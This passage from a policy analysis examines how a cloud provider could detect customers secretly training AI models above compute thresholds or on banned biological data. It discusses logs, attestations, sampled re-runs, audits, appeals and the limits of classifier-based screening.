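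If the answer isn't convincing, the customer can restart its service in confidential mode with software that can only run inference. The restart doesn't show what ran during the previous week, and the new setup has to cover all 5,000 chips for the rest of the rental. An honest customer may still refuse because its chips are too old or the slowdown is too expensive.

The neutral company can then pick random requests from the chatbot's logs, run them through the declared model and compare the answers with those in the logs. It can also estimate how much chip time the logged requests should have needed. If they account for only a third of the 5,000 chips, the customer has to explain the rest. Slow software may be the reason. This check works only if the customer committed to the logs before the alarm.

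Pausing all 5,000 chips for a week would waste about $1.7 million in rent at $2 per chip-hour and take the chatbot offline. A milder option, if the alarm came on day 30, is to cut the customer to 3,200 chips. At 34% utilisation, a training run would then finish the 90 days just below 10²⁵ FLOP. A more cautious provider would cut further, since the run's utilisation might be higher.

Heim and colleagues call for "a process for appeal and corrective action" but do not design one. The outside reviewer could rule on an appeal within two days, and the provider could pay for lost chip time if it had stopped the customer's work wrongly. That would give the provider a reason to be careful, but it might also make the provider reluctant to stop a real violator. The law could therefore protect the provider from further claims if it had followed the agreed steps.

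The provider would report a customer only if these steps left reasonable grounds for suspicion. Its report could contain the declaration, chip-hours, alarms and results of each step, without any code or data. Under current US law, the provider might need the customer's consent or legal process to share even this much. The authority would then decide whether to seek a warrant.

If everything went well, the five honest customers would clear themselves and the provider would report the other two. However, an honest customer with older chips and poor logs might not be able to clear itself.

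### Auditing the logs

Better logs would help honest customers clear themselves. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, November 2026) describes what the logs might contain. It proposes that AI companies disclose how much of their computing goes towards making AI more capable. A company would log the chip-hours, chip type, time and user of every job. For research jobs, it would also log the code and datasets. For inference, it would also log the model, the number of tokens and whether the output feeds into training.

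AI systems and staff would sort the jobs into categories, and the company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. Each disclosure would also describe about 30 projects chosen at random from those the company says do not improve AI capabilities. Projects that used more compute would be more likely to be chosen. A third-party auditor would check the disclosure.

*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) divides the auditing into two tasks: checking that the computing the auditor can see matches the company's account, and checking that there is no hidden computing. A cloud provider can help detect hidden computing on its own premises because it bills for every chip. Over two weeks, 5,000 chips provide 1.68 million chip-hours. If the customer's log accounts for 1.5 million, the missing 180,000 chip-hours would be enough for up to 6.4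 × 10²³ FLOP at the full 16-bit rate.

The total can be right even if the descriptions are false. At that rate, an illegal run would take at least 26% of the chatbot company's chip time over 90 days. A random sample of 30 jobs, weighted by chip time, would almost certainly include part of it. But a company that labels training as inference can also write a misleading description, so the auditor would have to examine the sampled jobs as well as their descriptions. The auditor would then see material that the provider has promised not to read.

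Sensors on the network cables could make the logs harder to fake. In the working draft on rival states, these sensors send the verifier hashes of all the traffic, while the data stays with its owner. The verifier later picks random samples, and the owner must supply the matching data to a secure computer inside the data centre. The verifier can also recheck old samples when better software becomes available. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) has a similar goal, to provide evidence that a cluster ran no undeclared jobs, but it leaves open whether the declared jobs were legal.

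Dean and Larsen argue that their basic method would not withstand determined cheating, but that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. This figure is an untested estimate, and in a blog version of the proposal, Larsen and Dean (2026) say they are "not very confident in any given detail". If the error is a share of all the customer's computing, 6% of 5,000 H100s is at most 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP over 90 days at the 16-bit rate, well below the limit. For a customer with more than about 22,000 H100s, 6% would be enough to hide an illegal run.

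The consequences of a mistake also differ between an audit and an accusation. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would rather count some harmless work as capabilities work than miss work that speeds up AI progress. That makes sense when the result is a percentage in a disclosure and a mistake only uses up some of the company's allowance, but less sense when the result could be a pause in service.

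Some customers will have gaps in their logs because they promised their own users not to keep records. OpenAI announced a zero data retention option of this kind for frontier models in August 2026. Vaughan-Nichols (2026) writes in *OpenAI Unveils Zero Data Retention for Frontier Models, Previews Privacy-Preserving Safety System* that the option is meant for organisations that handle sensitive material such as health and financial records. OpenAI also previewed a system intended to detect patterns of misuse without exposing what customers wrote.

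Under Dean and Larsen's proposal, the log for these jobs would still include the model, the number of tokens and the chip-hours, but no transcript. An auditor could therefore check whether the chip-hours were plausible. Running 10 billion tokens through a model with 70 billion weights takes about 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, or 400 H100-hours at full speed. If the log showed 40,000 hours, the auditor should ask why. But the auditor could not re-run the conversations, or check whether the company had used the answers to train another model.

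A cautious auditor would count these jobs as unaccounted compute unless an attestation covered them. If they made up less than 26% of the chatbot company's chip time, they would be too small to conceal a run above 10²⁵ FLOP at the 16-bit rate. At 30%, they would be large enough, and the company would need an attestation for at least some of them.

### The same procedure for biological data

Now suppose another law bans training on certain dangerous biological data, such as data on what makes viruses more contagious, in any run above 10²³ FLOP. One server with eight H100s could exceed that in 90 days. The size filter now leaves perhaps 5,000 of the 20,000 customers. Suppose 1,500 of them are training models, and two of those are using the banned data.

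At the same error rates, the classifier flags about 1,480 customers that are training and 110 that are not. Both violators are probably among them, but so is almost every customer that trains legally. About one flagged customer in 800 is a violator, and more telemetry won't improve that ratio much, because the classifier already recognises training correctly.

| Step | Undeclared training above 10²⁵ FLOP | Training on banned biological data |
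|---|---|---|
| Filter by size | Leaves 200 customers | Leaves 5,000 customers |
| Verify identity | Links accounts with the same owner | Finds biology companies, most of them law-abiding |
| Collect declarations | Gives the provider a claim to test against telemetry | Gives the provider a claim that telemetry can't test |
| Classify jobs | Leaves about 7 customers | Leaves about 1,590 customers |
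| Request an attestation | Can show that software only runs inference, or how much it trained | Helps only if approved software examines the data |
| Re-run a sample | Can expose false logs | Gives a match even if the customer disguised the data |

The provider could still ask all 1,590 customers what data they use, but a violator would say "web text", and the provider could not disprove this from its records. Pausing or reporting customers at this point would punish hundreds of legal businesses for every violator.

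The procedure can continue only if a person or a program examines the data. A program inside a TEE could do so without exposing the data, though a customer might still fool it. The provider would have to require every customer training above 10²³ FLOP to use the program, not just the few it suspects.

A tip could narrow the search in a way that telemetry can't. If an employee told the authorities that a company was training on the banned data, the provider's records could show when it had trained and on how many chips. Investigators could use those records to support a warrant request, but they would have to open the company's files to find out whether the employee was right.
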